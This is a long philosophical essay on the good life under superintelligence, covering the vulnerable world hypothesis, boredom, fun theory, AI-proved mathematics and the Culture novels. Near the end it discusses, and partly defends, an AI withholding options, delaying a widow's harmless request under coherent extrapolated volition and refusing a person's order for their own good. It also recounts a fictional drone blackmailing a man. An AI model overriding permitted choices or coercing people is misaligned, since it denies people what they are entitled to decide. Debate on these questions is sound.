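By this classification, Williamson's robots cause an existential catastrophe without killing anybody. Permanent oppression counts because it would destroy most of the value of the future, as extinction would. The idea that oppression could be permanent was speculative in 2002, since every tyranny so far has had mortal rulers and foreign rivals. *AGI and lock in* argues that artificial general intelligence would remove these limits, because institutions built on it could preserve a set of values precisely and pursue them for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. The category of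 crunches is more controversial, because someone who would be content with a million years of happy, ordinary human life has no reason to call that a catastrophe.

Seventeen years later, Bostrom gave the strongest modern argument for accepting less liberty in exchange for safety. His vulnerable world hypothesis compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white or grey, meaning helpful or mixed, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will reach a level at which civilisation is almost certain to be devastated unless it changes how it governs itself. In Bostrom's main example, which Hanson quotes in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, anyone could make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Physics happens to make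 nuclear bombs hard to build, but nobody knew that beforehand.

The Next Web (2019) lists the four remedies Bostrom considered: restricting technology, ensuring that no large population has the usual human range of motives, extremely effective preventive policing, and effective global governance. He put most weight on the last two. To show what policing might require, he imagined everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones, while AI screened the recordings and alerted human officers to anything suspicious.

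A calculation shows why he thought ordinary policing would fail. If one person in a hundred million would use such a bomb to cause as much destruction as possible, a world of eight billion people contains 80 of them. Police who stop each one with 99% reliability still have a 55% chance of missing at least one. To bring that chance below 1%, they must be about 99.99% reliable. The paper's conclusion, reproduced in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis by Bostrom*, therefore describes the missing capacity as stopping individuals and small groups "with extremely high reliability".

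*On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* objects that few people want to cause a global catastrophe. That is true, and if only one person in a hundred billion wanted to, there would probably be no such person alive. But the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo hoped to bring on the end of the world. It tried to make biological weapons and released nerve gas in the Tokyo underground in 1995. Constant surveillance, the proposed remedy, could also add to the number of attackers by radicalising people who would otherwise have stayed harmless.

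A more serious difficulty is that permanent tyranny would be worse than the devastation that surveillance is meant to prevent. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a critique, quotes Bostrom's threshold for devastation: the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a loss of more than half of global output for over a decade. Today 15% would mean 1.2 billion deaths, which would be unprecedented, but Europe lost a larger share of its people to the Black Death and recovered. Nobody recovers from a permanent tyranny, by definition. If worldwide surveillance made such a tyranny even moderately likely, it could do more harm than good by Bostrom's own 2002 standard. His best reply is that if bombs were easy to make, people would keep using them. In his scenario the wars might end only when nobody could build a bomb any longer, and a civilisation that can't safely rebuild can't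 recover either.

Bostrom did not claim to have settled this. He discussed the dangers of surveillance and world government, and in the comments on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, its author accepted that Bostrom was offering a reason in favour of both rather than a verdict. How strong that reason is depends on how likely the vulnerable world hypothesis is to be true, and Bostrom said only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The estimate will probably stay uncertain, because people can test the hypothesis only by making more discoveries and inventions. Meanwhile, narrower measures, such as controls on equipment for making dangerous viruses, would reduce the risk from the catastrophic technologies people can already foresee, without recording everyone's conversations.

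Superintelligence may itself be a black ball, and it is the one companies are trying hardest to draw. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) considers only people who are now alive, and compares building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. They will all die of ageing within decades without superintelligence, but might live for 1,400 years with it, a figure he derives from present death rates. In his simplest model, someone with 40 years left gains on average by accepting a risk of death of up to 97%, because a 3% chance of 1,400 years is worth 42 years. His fuller models, which allow for progress in safety and for people who value distant years less, still often favour accepting a high risk. *Nick Bostrom optimal timing for superintelligence* says that in many scenarios the results favour a useful but short pause, and that Bostrom draws no specific policy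 from them.

The surgery comparison treats an imposed risk as a chosen one. A patient can refuse an operation, but launching a superintelligence would expose everyone to the risk, including people who would rather keep their remaining 40 years than take a small chance of living 1,400. Because the simplest model uses averages, it also ignores who bears the loss. It gives the same answer for a 97% chance that everyone dies as for a certainty that 97% of people die so that the rest can live for 1,400 years, though hardly anyone would accept the second on behalf of strangers.

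## Would there be anything new left to do?

If a guardian prevented 99% of fatal accidents, people would have an average of 60,000 years to fill. Writers on long life have feared that people would lose any wish to go on living, that there would be nothing left to discover in science and art, or that a mind would fill up and start to repeat itself. An answer to one of these fears may not answer the others, since someone could be bored in a world full of unsolved problems, or spend centuries happily learning things that other people already know.

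### Would a long life become boring?

The best-known argument that an endless life would become tedious is "The Makropulos Case" (1973), by the British philosopher Bernard Williams. The essay takes its title from a play by Karel Čapek about Elina Makropulos, whose father, a court physician, tried out an elixir of life on her. At 342 she finds everything joyless. According to The Philosophers' Magazine's *Life Is Good*, she throws away a second dose that would give her another three hundred years.

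Williams thought this would happen to anyone like us. His argument starts from what he called categorical desires, such as wanting to finish a book or bring up a child, which give a person a reason to stay alive. Wanting a toothache to stop gives no such reason, because death would stop it too. If Elina's character stays the same, everything that matters to someone of that character will eventually have happened to her. If her character changes enough to give her new categorical desires, the woman who enjoys the later centuries may want such different things that the young Elina has little reason to look forward to those centuries.

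The essay annoyed people who hoped to live longer. Cryonics (1991), a magazine for people who want their bodies frozen after death in case future doctors can revive them, counted Williams among the "apologists for death". The philosopher Samuel Scheffler made the more useful objection that the argument applies to a very long life as much as to an endless one, according to a summary by the think tank IEET. Elina gave up at 342, and even at Bone's accident rate, more than half of all people who don't age would live longer than that.

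John Martin Fischer, an American philosopher, replied in 1994 that Williams had overlooked the difference between pleasures that people exhaust and pleasures that they can repeat. Someone who climbs a mountain to prove they can overcome a fear of heights may never want to do it again. But people keep enjoying good food, music, sex and prayer all their lives if they space them out suitably. Fischer also thought Williams had set too high a standard, since ordinary lives contain plenty of tedium and are still worth living.

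Fischer's reply defeats the claim that boredom *must* come to everyone. There is no evidence on whether human psychology would let such pleasures last for thousands of years, because the longest verified human life is 122 years. A defender of Bernard Williams could still argue that only a few unusual people would enjoy a life that long, and that nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them. But the bet is bad only for someone who can't get out of it. Elina could refuse the elixir, whereas Caroline, in Roger Williams's novel, could not die. Under a guardian that respects volition, people could try a thousand years and then decide again, so they would need the freedom to stop more than an accurate forecast of when they would get bored.

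### Would discovery come to an end?

The molecular biologist Gunther Stent argued in *The Coming of the Golden Age* (1969) that progress in both science and art was nearly over. Some sciences have a limited subject. Once geographers have mapped the Earth, they have no more continents to find, and Stent thought genetics was similar. Other sciences, such as physics, have no obvious limit, but he expected them to be limited by what people can afford and understand. Artists had kept their work new by dropping one convention after another, and few conventions remained to drop. He also thought that people who grew up in comfort would lose the drive to achieve things.

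Within a few years, biologists had learned to splice DNA, which transformed the field he thought was nearly finished. His point about limited subjects has held up better, because a science can end if there is only so much to find out.

Vinge noted that Stent himself had said the development of transhuman intelligence would overturn his forecast. It would overturn the forecast only in part. A smarter mind might understand physics that we can't, but it couldn't discover a new continent on Earth. If there is a single set of basic physical laws, it would also finish finding them sooner than we would. So a superintelligence could hasten the end of fundamental discovery in some subjects while opening up others.

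### When a mind fills up

Vinge worried that an individual mind that never grows could not live for ever, because within a few thousand years it would turn from a person into something like "a repeating tape loop".

The reason cannot be that the mind runs out of states. A memory of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible states. A closed machine that follows fixed rules must eventually return to an earlier state and then repeat the same sequence, but that can take an extremely long time. A mind that changed state a trillion times a second for 3,000 years would pass through about 10²³ states, which 77 bits can provide. If each of the 10¹⁴ synapses in a human brain stored only one bit, the number of possible states would have about 30 trillion digits.

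Vinge's point must therefore concern what the mind experiences as new. Two states that differ in one synapse would feel the same, and two days in the same job can differ in many details yet teach the same thing. A mind that has room for a million separate lessons and learns one a day would fill up after about 2,700 years. It would then have to stop learning, forget an old lesson for each new one, or grow.

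Forgetting has an advantage, because a mind that forgets can enjoy the same discovery again. Only someone with a complete record of its life could see the repetition. People already reread detective stories once they have forgotten who did it. The harm would come from forgetting friends, promises and unfinished work, so the value of forgetting depends largely on whether people could choose what to forget.

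Vinge's remedy was growth, but he doubted that it would save the person. He asked what fellow-feeling a mind that had become great enough could have, looking back, with the soul it used to be. This problem is close to Williams's dilemma about character, and it seems less serious if the growth is gradual. Most adults want very little of what they wanted at five, yet few think of growing up as death. A series of small changes, each of which the person welcomes, also differs from a sudden replacement, although the child might still dislike the eventual adult.

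Growth also takes matter. Under Yudkowsky's plan for sharing out the planets, each person would own about 4 × 10¹⁷ kg. A mind that started at 1,000 kg and doubled every thousand years would use all of this in less than 50,000 years. If it instead added 1,000 kg every thousand years, it could keep growing for about 4 × 10¹⁷ years, long after the last stars had burned out. Slow growth could therefore last almost indefinitely, provided that each addition brought enough novelty.

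### The Rubik's Cube argument

Yudkowsky tried to show that it would. In *Singularity Fun Theory* he looked for just one kind of fun that never runs out, since one would be enough. His argument has six steps:

1. Solving a complicated new problem can be fun, particularly if it breaks into smaller problems, which break into smaller ones still.
2. Smarter minds are better at generalising, so they tire of any given problem sooner.
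3. They can also understand problems that used to be beyond them, and there are more of these than of the problems they have outgrown.
4. The number of possible problems grows exponentially with the length of their description.
5. An abstract puzzle won't hold anyone's interest for a million years unless they care about it. People would therefore connect their emotions to the problems, with rewards for progress on each part as well as for the final solution.
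6. So a mind that keeps growing need never run out of problems that are both new to it and absorbing.

Yudkowsky's main example is the Rubik's Cube. Working out how to solve one is a real discovery for somebody who has never seen anything like it. The next scrambled cube is less fun, and before long they need a new game, such as looking at a cube after a few turns and working out how to reverse exactly those turns. Most people would see a four-dimensional version as a completely new problem, but a smarter mind might see at once that it had already solved it. In his view, such a mind is easily bored by human problems, as humans are by tasks that could occupy an ape for years, but it is not easily bored in general.

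He modelled the fifth step on eating, which gives pleasure through taste, smell and chewing rather than in one burst proportional to the calories. He proposed attaching similarly layered emotions to problem-solving, and engaging the social emotions with ever more complex games. He thought it would be less enlightened to eat a million bags of virtual crisps without gaining weight, and least enlightened to switch on the brain's pleasure centre directly.

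The argument's weak point is its assumption that more problems mean more fun. Each extra bit of description doubles the number of possible problems, but it may not add any new lessons. A Rubik's Cube has about 43 quintillion positions, and one method solves them all. Similarly, there are 810,000 problems that multiply one three-digit number by another, but someone who has learned long multiplication would learn nothing new from the last of them.

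Yudkowsky admitted that he would need a more mathematical theory than he had to show that comprehensible problems, or the amount of fun, also grow exponentially with intelligence. His evidence was the step from apes to humans, which seems to have enormously enlarged the range of enjoyable problems. That is only one step, and humans are judging the result of their own change. He also admitted that his answer assumes people keep part of their human make-up, and that a drive to solve puzzles is ultimately as arbitrary as a taste for fat.

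He made the argument more modest in his 2008 essay *Complex Novelty*, counting only problems that are hard enough to be interesting and easy enough to be worth attempting. Learning "uses up fun", as he put it, because nobody can have the same stroke of genius twice. But it also brings harder problems within reach. For instance, inventing group theory, the mathematics of symmetry, is easier after solving a Rubik's Cube.

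This version does not need exponential growth. Yudkowsky thought that even if the number of worthwhile problems for a brain of size *N* grew only as *N*², it would far exceed what anyone could work through before moving on. For example, if a mind grows by the same amount every century and solves problems at a steady rate, the supply of problems grows with the square of time while the number solved grows only in proportion to time, so the mind never runs out. If the supply grew only with the logarithm of *N*, the mind would eventually run out. Yudkowsky gave reasons to hope for the faster rate but no proof.

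Yudkowsky's best reason for thinking there would always be something new to do comes from the theory of computation. Among simple programs with *N* internal states that start from a blank memory and eventually stop, the slowest runs for 1, 6, 21 and 107 steps as *N* goes from one to four. For five states it runs for 47,176,870 steps, which was only a conjecture when he wrote and which an online group of mostly amateur mathematicians proved in 2024. No single method can find the answer for every *N*, so anyone who keeps going to larger values will always need another new idea.

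This is also a good reply to Stent, because it means that mathematics, at least, can never be finished. Yudkowsky himself called it a suggestive rather than conclusive argument about fun. One reader of the essay compared an eternity of proving theorems that made life no easier to the punishment of Sisyphus.

### Why does editing away boredom seem like cheating?

Yudkowsky wrote *Complex Novelty* partly in horror at a character in Greg Egan's 1994 novel *Permutation City*. Peer is an upload whose "exoself", a program that manages his mind, gives him a new passion at random intervals. He has written more than three hundred comic operas, studied the brain for 67 years and proved new theorems in group theory. He now carves table legs. He has made 162,329 of them and can imagine nothing more satisfying than reaching 200,000.

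Yudkowsky took the passage to imply that little is worth doing after some mathematics, a few operas and the mystery of consciousness. A reader pointed out that the exoself picks the hobbies at random, so Peer may not have run out of things to do. That is a fair reading, and it makes the novel poor evidence that fun is limited. Something still seems wrong with Peer, though, because he is never bored only as a result of having his mind altered.

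Yudkowsky wanted people to do a good deal of editing of their own emotions, so that can't be the whole problem. In *In Praise of Boredom*, published a month later, he imagined a conscious chess program that enjoys every new game until it gains access to its own code. It then sees itself run the same routine each time, and all its games start to look alike. He thought such a mind could reasonably stop itself from being bored by its own workings, just as people aren't bored by breathing. It could also exempt its most general habits, such as learning from evidence. But he thought people should keep wanting novelty for its own sake at the level between these, where they choose what to do and think about.

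He did not expect every intelligent mind to want this. A machine whose only goal was to make paperclips would look for better methods for as long as the search was worthwhile, then use the best one forever without getting bored. People would therefore have to preserve boredom deliberately. He listed it with sympathy and consciousness as one of the three qualities whose loss would remove most of the future's value.

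On this view, Peer cheats because boredom is a sign that people have stopped learning, and he has got rid of his boredom without learning anything. The argument assumes that a life without new insights is worse even for someone who doesn't mind. Hanson asked in the comments whether this was the human idea of boredom or only Yudkowsky's. He wrote that plenty of people are happy to keep winning in the same way year after year.

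Another commenter turned this into a question about resources. Some players enjoy the same racing game thousands of times, while others want a new and more complex adventure each time, which could take far more energy. Giving everyone an equal share of the Solar System would work reasonably well, because each person could use their share however they liked and nobody would have to judge whose fun was better.

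Peer's case is also worrying, even if Hanson is right, because his contentment is no evidence that the edit was a good idea. A person who can no longer be bored will always say they are content, as Williamson's Sledge did after the robots operated on him. One safeguard would be to restore the capacity for boredom every century or so and ask the person whether they want to go on. A guardian could offer this without forbidding pursuits such as Peer's carving of table legs.

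### Attempts to define fun and interest

Ziesche and Yampolskiy (2016), in *Artificial Fun*, tried to make the question precise. They defined a function, fun(mind, information), whose value is either true or false. It is true if the mind is able to turn the information into knowledge and, in addition, either has never done so before or enjoys the process of doing it. They call the pleasure of new information "novelty fun" and the pleasure of working on it "process fun". Their examples include these:

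| | Information that is new to the mind | Information the mind already has |
|---|---|---|
| **New process** | Euclid proves that there are infinitely many prime numbers | Euler, who knows Euclid's result, proves it in a different way |
| **Routine process** | A biologist on an ordinary expedition finds a new species of beetle | Somebody washes the dishes |

They then asked whether any human mind has an infinite supply of fun, meaning that the function is true for infinitely many pieces of information, and said that they could not prove it. A mind of fixed size provably doesn't. If it can take in at most *n* bits at a time, it can only ever take in fewer than 2ⁿ⁺¹ different pieces of information, a huge but finite number. Endless novelty of this kind therefore requires a mind that grows, as Vinge thought.

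The definition is also too broad. It counts as fun all new information that a mind can understand, which would include an unfamiliar telephone directory, although Ziesche and Yampolskiy observe that many novelties are boring. It also counts Peer's making of table legs, because he enjoys it. Ziesche and Yampolskiy mention the philosopher David Pearce's hope that technology will make boredom "neurochemically impossible", and they accept that even endless dishwashing would be continuous fun for a mind altered in this way. A definition that depends only on what a mind enjoys can't explain what Peer is missing.

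In his 2024 book *Deep Utopia*, about life after technology has solved every practical problem, Bostrom addresses this by distinguishing the feeling of boredom from whether an activity or a life is interesting in itself. He expects technology to be able to remove the feeling. In these terms, Peer is fascinated by something that isn't interesting in itself.

Bostrom takes seriously the possibility that interest in this objective sense could run short, because the most profound discoveries tend to come early. A baby discovers that there is a world containing lasting objects and other people, and nothing an adult learns is likely to be as momentous. If so, people make their greatest discoveries before they can talk. Most still find the rest of their lives worth living, which suggests either that smaller discoveries are enough or that interest is only one of several things that make a life good.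 The harder question is who decides what is interesting, and a guardian that enforced one answer would be much more intrusive than the Sysop.

### New to the world or new to the person

A discovery can be new to the world or only new to the person who makes it. Yudkowsky came across the ideas behind the Rubik's Cube as a boy, long after mathematicians had worked them out, and enjoyed them no less. Machines that outpace people at making discoveries will use up what is new to the world, but they will leave nearly everything that is new to each person.

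How long that would last depends on how much of human knowledge is repetition. Google estimated in 2010 that there were about 130 million different books. Reading them all at one a day would take 356,000 years. If only one in a thousand contained a lesson missing from the others, reading the useful ones would take 356 years, only slightly longer than Elina Makropulos lived.

A reader of *Complex Novelty* doubted that personal novelty would be enough. If people could copy an insight straight into their brains, learning it would take no effort, and learning it slowly would feel like pretending. Only what is new to everyone would then be fun, and there might not be enough natural problems for everyone. The objection seems too pessimistic about pastimes, since people enjoy crosswords even when the answers are printed at the back, but it is more convincing about a life's work.

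Mathematics offers some evidence, because machines now make major discoveries in the field. DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026) reports that Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and the AI system Claude took about six weeks to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a question about the prime numbers that had been open for 167 years. The proof consists of about 17 million lines of code, which a computer has checked. Mathematicians know that the hypothesis is true but are still working out why, so understanding the proof would be new to almost everyone.

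Three MIT graduate students, Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers in mathematics at nearly sixty institutions for their paper *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (October 2026). According to Romero (2026), in *AI Won't Kill Math But Empty Classrooms Will*, 77% felt less motivated to do research and 10% felt more motivated. If an AI solved a problem they were working on, 86 respondents would be very unhappy and six would be very happy. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* reports that 76.5% of those who answered that question would be dissatisfied.

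These figures seem to show that being first matters a great deal, but they also reflect fear about jobs. About three quarters of those who answered expected AI to make a permanent academic post harder to get, and a young researcher loses a publication when a machine solves their problem. Some of this unhappiness would disappear in a world where nobody needs a salary. The respondents also volunteered for the survey, and people who were upset may have been more likely to take part. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* draws on interviews with more than twenty mathematicians in Philadelphia, from new graduate students to prominent professors, and its reporter was surprised that many were optimistic. Those interviews took place before the largest results of the autumn.

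Respondents to the survey said they had chosen mathematics more to understand a field deeply and to create or appreciate beauty than to solve problems, DeepTech reports. People can still do most of this when a machine finds the result first. Yet more than half said they would leave mathematics if the only work left were to digest and explain proofs by AI. Some objected that nobody would pay for such work and that AI would soon do it too.

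Older mathematicians disagree about what mathematics is for. In *Navigating the AI crisis*, Aougab (2026) describes colleagues who care most about truth and would say that mathematics flourishes as long as someone or something keeps producing it. Aougab himself thinks mathematics is by definition a human practice. Tristan Buckmaster made a similar point at an MIT panel in November, saying that mathematics needs human understanding to be important (reported in Chu (2026), *Following the “mathocalypse,” mathematicians consider the future*). The first view implies that machines have brought a golden age, while Aougab's implies that their proofs add little until people understand them, which leaves people with a growing amount of work.

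Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, propose that mathematicians care less about who proved a theorem first and give more credit for understanding and explaining. Discovering something new to oneself would then count for more. This might help mathematicians who are unhappy about losing the race to be first, but it offers less to those who would rather leave the profession than spend their careers explaining a machine's work.

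One respondent to the survey compared a proof by AI to a bridge between two mountain peaks. Every plank is sound and you can walk across safely, but if you have never touched the rock in the valley, you will never really understand why the bridge has to be there. This mathematician seems to miss the work of reaching a proof more than the honour of being first. A superintelligence could leave people that work by withholding the answer until they asked for it, or by giving only a hint. People would then need the freedom not to be told, which few have had to think about. It would be hard to protect because some people would want to announce a result that others still wanted to find. Someone hoping to settle the Riemann hypothesis could learn from the news that it had already been settled.

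## Would a person's choices still matter if machines chose better?

Nobody stops a mathematician from working on a theorem that a machine has already proved, but part of the reason for doing the work has gone. Superintelligence could do the same to most human decisions, in at least three ways:

- A machine arranges the outcome before the person decides.
- A machine gives such good advice that nobody sensible would ignore it.
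- Nothing important depends on what people do, because machines will take care of it anyway.

None of this requires coercion, so a guardian that blocks only violations of rights would allow all of it.

Good advice could make a person's own judgement useless. Suppose you get 80% of yes-or-no decisions right, the machine gets 99% right, and your mistakes are independent of its mistakes. When the two of you disagree, the machine is right about 96% of the time. You would do best never to overrule it, so your own opinion would no longer affect what you do. This applies only to decisions that have a right answer independent of you. Promising to look after a sick friend is different, because you are making a commitment, not guessing who would make the best nurse.

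### The Culture

The best-known picture of a free society run by benevolent machines is the Culture, the setting of a series of novels by the Scottish writer Iain M. Banks that began with *Consider Phlebas* in 1987. *A Few Notes on the Culture* (Banks, 1994) describes a society of about thirty trillion people spread across the galaxy. Most live in artificial habitats such as Orbitals, rings three million kilometres across that orbit stars. Superintelligent machines called Minds run the starships and many of the habitats.

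The Culture has no money, because people can have almost anything they ask for. It also has no laws. People who behave badly stop getting invitations to parties, and a murderer gets a slap-drone, a machine that follows them for life to make sure they never kill again. Anyone may call a referendum on any issue, and every human or machine affected has one vote. Banks believed that a planned economy could be more productive and morally better than a market, so he started from the opposite political position to the extropians but arrived at a society about as free as the one they wanted. The New Atlantis' *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* describes the Culture's philosophy as liberalism "writ not just large but as large as possible", and adds that one can't understand the Culture without the Minds that govern it.

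Banks recognised a weakness in his utopia, the Culture. People hate to feel exploited, he wrote, but they also hate to feel useless. Machines too simple to be conscious do the drudgery, and the amount of supervision can be adjusted to match how much of it people want to do. Even so, a life of pure enjoyment would seem slightly empty, so people rely on Contact, the organisation that deals with other civilisations and tries to improve them, to feel "vicariously useful". Starships don't need their human passengers, but even the most arrogant ones "at least pretend to listen" when guests suggest a detour to watch a supernova.

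In *The Player of Games* (1988), the Culture's best game player travels to a cruel empire that chooses its ruler through an enormous game, and his success there helps bring the empire down. He agreed to go because a drone had blackmailed him, and the reader later learns that the drone was working for Contact. His playing mattered a great deal even though machines had arranged his decision to play, so a person can have an important effect on the world without controlling it.

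### Supporting characters

Yudkowsky considered the Culture the standard that other fictional utopias had to surpass, and in *Amputation of Destiny* (2008) he tried to say what was wrong with it. He compared it to C. S. Lewis's Narnia, where four children go to war against the White Witch, but the lion Aslan defeats her and could have led the army without them. Similarly, the Minds leave the Culture's humans with nothing to do that a Mind couldn't do better. Yudkowsky asked readers whether they would prefer the same health, wealth and freedom without any Minds "to usurp the role of main character".

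He did not think good works could solve the problem, because a life that is worth living only while there are victims to rescue loses its purpose once there are none, and the Minds could rescue them faster than people could. A later post, *the culture novels as a dystopia*, argues that the Minds could build artificial bodies more effective than any of the human agents in the novels, and calls the humans' role a sham.

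One reader replied with the economic principle of comparative advantage, by which even a country that is worse at making everything can gain by specialising and trading. Another answered with an example. Suppose a Mind can make 1,000 widgets or 2,000 gadgets in a year, and a human can make one of either. Together they can produce 501 widgets and 1,000 gadgets. But if the matter that supports the human could support a second Mind instead, two Minds would produce 1,000 widgets and 2,000 gadgets. Trade therefore gives humans a useful role only while nobody has a better use for the resources they live on. In the Culture those resources are safe, but contributing one extra widget would give a person little sense of purpose.

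The complaint about main characters confuses mattering in history with mattering to the people around you. Very few people today are main characters in history, and most don't seem to mind, because they are main characters in their own families and friendships. A Mind that runs a habitat need not take that away. Yudkowsky wasn't troubled by far greater minds existing somewhere in an immense universe, but he objected to having them on "the local playing field". The objection is strongest for people, such as doctors and inventors, whose sense of purpose depends on doing something that others need and can't easily get elsewhere.

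Yudkowsky wanted humans to grow gradually into Minds themselves, and nobody to create new superintelligent persons in the meantime. A commenter pointed out that at least one of six billion people would want to become a Mind immediately, and would then overshadow everyone else as the Culture's Minds do. To prevent this, somebody would have to limit how fast people may improve themselves. It is strange for a transhumanist to support such a limit, and the Sysop of 2001 would not have allowed one, since it was supposed to make anyone superintelligent on request.

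### Help that leaves something to do

In *Free to Optimize* (2009), Yudkowsky tried to work out how a superintelligence could help people without making their efforts pointless. He warned that its help could be so thorough that outcomes would no longer depend on what people chose, or that people could count on it so much that they would stop trying, as some heirs to large trust funds do.

He illustrated the first danger with an AI whose goal is for you to have at least $1 million. It predicts that you will earn $999,750, so it gives you $250. You appear to have earned 99.975% of the money yourself. But if the AI had predicted that you would do nothing, it would have given you the whole million, so your work made no difference to the total. An AI that gave you $1 million whatever you did would have helped you more and, in this sense, interfered less.

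| You earn | AI tops you up to $1 million | AI always gives $250 | AI always gives $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $1,000,000 | $250 | $1,000,000 |
| $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $500,250 | $1,500,000 |
| $999,750 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |

Someone who earns $999,750 receives $250 from an AI that tops everyone up to $1 million, and the same from an AI that always gives $250. The two AIs would give different amounts only if that person had earned a different sum, which the person never experiences. So people could not tell from their own lives whether their choices mattered, and would have to know the AI's policy.

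Yudkowsky's solution is a world with better basic rules that are stable and simple enough for people to understand and use. He had been surprised to learn that courts follow precedent to make the law predictable, so that people can plan. He had assumed they did it out of respect for the past. Gravity is predictable in the same way, so people learn how it works and build aeroplanes that fly, rather than praying for gravity to ignore them. In the essay *What I Think, If Not Why*, written a few weeks earlier, he imagined a superintelligence that sets up better rules, becomes as silent as the laws of nature, and vanishes when nobody needs it any more.

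A reader doubted that good rules could be as simple as gravity, because preventing torture requires recognising it, which takes something like a mind. Yudkowsky replied that rules need only be simple *to people*. Judges do something very complicated, but other humans can often predict their decisions because human minds work alike. That helps with familiar crimes but less with new kinds of harm among uploads, where people would have to guess how the superintelligence would interpret the rules.

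If the superintelligence can foresee what each set of rules would lead to, it would be choosing the results along with the rules, much as the AI with the $250 did. Yudkowsky accepted that how the AI reaches its decision is part of what matters. It would have to choose rules for their general merits and avoid steering particular lives towards particular ends. Nobody outside the AI could easily check that it had done so. Still, a rule that guarantees everyone a minimum, like the flat gift of $1 million, leaves people plenty to decide even if the AI can guess what they will do.

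### Effort and unwanted options

In "High Challenge", an essay from December 2008, Yudkowsky imagined somebody who has spent twenty years looking for a cure for cancer when aliens offer one for thirty dollars. They should obviously take it, however much effort it makes unnecessary. But a runner wouldn't want a button that wins the race, and a computer game that only displayed the words "YOU WIN" would be worthless. He suggested that people who hope machines will abolish work should instead hope that machines will replace low-quality work with high-quality work.

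A reasonable policy for a helpful machine is to supply results where people want results and stay away where they want the activity. The policy doesn't settle cases where one person wants the activity and another needs the result. A surgeon may love operating, but patients will prefer a machine with a lower death rate. The patients' needs should come first, and the surgeon then loses the kind of work that mattered most to him.

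*Harmful Options*, another of Yudkowsky's essays from that month, argues that a machine's offer of help can do harm even to people who refuse it. The essay gives the example of a difficult computer game in which every level has a corridor that leads past all the enemies to the goal, with all the rewards on the way. Even if players never use the corridor, they can always see it out of the corner of their eye, and this makes the game less fun. Readers later recognised the problem from real games, including one in which players can crawl past almost any obstacle through the ventilation shafts.

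Yudkowsky's psychological evidence was weaker. He argued that people feel losses at least twice as strongly as gains, so somebody who picks one dessert out of fourteen may mainly notice the thirteen they gave up. A commenter pointed to later research that found no significant effect of this kind overall. Yudkowsky also cited an experiment in which people who had resisted a cookie did worse on mental tests afterwards. When 23 laboratories jointly tried in 2016 to reproduce the general effect, that self-control uses up mental energy, they found almost nothing. The corridor example doesn't depend on either finding, but it supports letting players lock the corridor themselves more than having a guardian lock it for them.

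"Devil's Offers", also from December 2008, deals with options that people might accept. It discusses John C. Wright's novel *The Golden Age*, in which superintelligent machines grant any peaceful request and nobody may cure a person against their will. An adult can delete their own judgement in a moment of anger, and nobody else may intervene. A summary reposted by MinibearRex (2013) in *seq rerun devils offers* adds the examples of customised drugs and a cheap escape into permanent virtual reality. Long lives make such offers much more dangerous. Someone with a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of giving in to one has a 63% chance of doing so within a thousand years.

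Yudkowsky's remedy was to let people do dangerous things only through their own skill. Someone who wanted to rewire their own brain would have to learn neuroscience first, in the hope that by then they would know better. For the most dangerous changes, they might have to make the scientific discoveries themselves, and he thought a singleton might be justified in banning standard textbooks in some fields. This protects people without forbidding the act itself, but it would leave the clever free to do what others could not. A person with severe depression might have the best reason to want an edit, but would struggle to spend thirty years studying for it. The singleton would also have to censor people who had learned the method, to stop them from telling their friends.

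The essay breaks with the Sysop of 2001. Yudkowsky wrote that in his "foolish youth" he had wanted a superintelligence to offer people options and do as they said. He had assured people that it would respect their decisions, and had believed this himself, because he was afraid of what they would say if he defended paternalism. He called this "a very pernicious sort of self-deception". The admission weakens his old challenge to name something harmless that a Sysop would forbid. By 2008 he was ready to accept that a benevolent superintelligence might withhold options that affect only the person who wants them.

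### What people would want if they knew more

The change had begun four years earlier, when Yudkowsky (2004) gave the word "volition" a new meaning in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Fred's *decision* is for box A, but his *volition*, in the new sense, is for box B, because he would choose it if he knew the facts.

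Coherent extrapolated volition applies this to all humanity. An AI would work out what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had spent longer growing up together. It would act where those wishes agree and leave matters open where they don't. It would also track three problems. *Spread* is how unpredictable a person's extrapolated wish is. *Muddle* is how much the wish contradicts itself, as when a person would complain whether or not they got a banana. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the wish to the person as they are now.

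Suppose a widow called Ana asks the AI to delete her love for her husband, who died last month, because she can't bear the grief. The AI might proceed as follows:

1. It predicts what Ana would say if she knew how grief like hers usually changes over the years. She would be less sure.
2. It predicts what she would say after another year of thought. She would want relief from the pain but would want to keep the love.
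3. It considers the person she wishes she were. She has always admired people who stay loyal to the dead, and wants that side of her to count.
4. It predicts how her views would develop as she talked with other people, including some who had chosen such an edit.
5. It checks how reliable the answer is. Nearly every likely version of Ana would regret the deletion, so the spread is low. She would accept this only after long discussion, so the distance is medium.
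6. It does the same for everybody else, and finds that almost all of them would want a year's delay before anyone makes an irreversible change to whom they love.

Ana's present choice now conflicts with her extrapolated wish, and she has to wait, although her request would harm nobody else. But the AI has not taken over her life. Yudkowsky expected it to set a few general rules and leave the details of individual lives alone. His first version of the plan also made it easier for extrapolated wishes to prevent something than to bring it about.

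### Is that paternalism?

Yudkowsky thought that if a person has heard an argument and still disagrees, that should settle the matter between humans, because people are bad at guessing one another's deeper wishes and too fond of interfering for someone's own good. He denied that the same rule suits a being with the power of a genie. If Fred angrily orders a genie to stop arguing and grant a wish that will kill him, the genie does not help him by obeying, and Yudkowsky saw little moral difference between "murder by genie bottle and murder by bullet".

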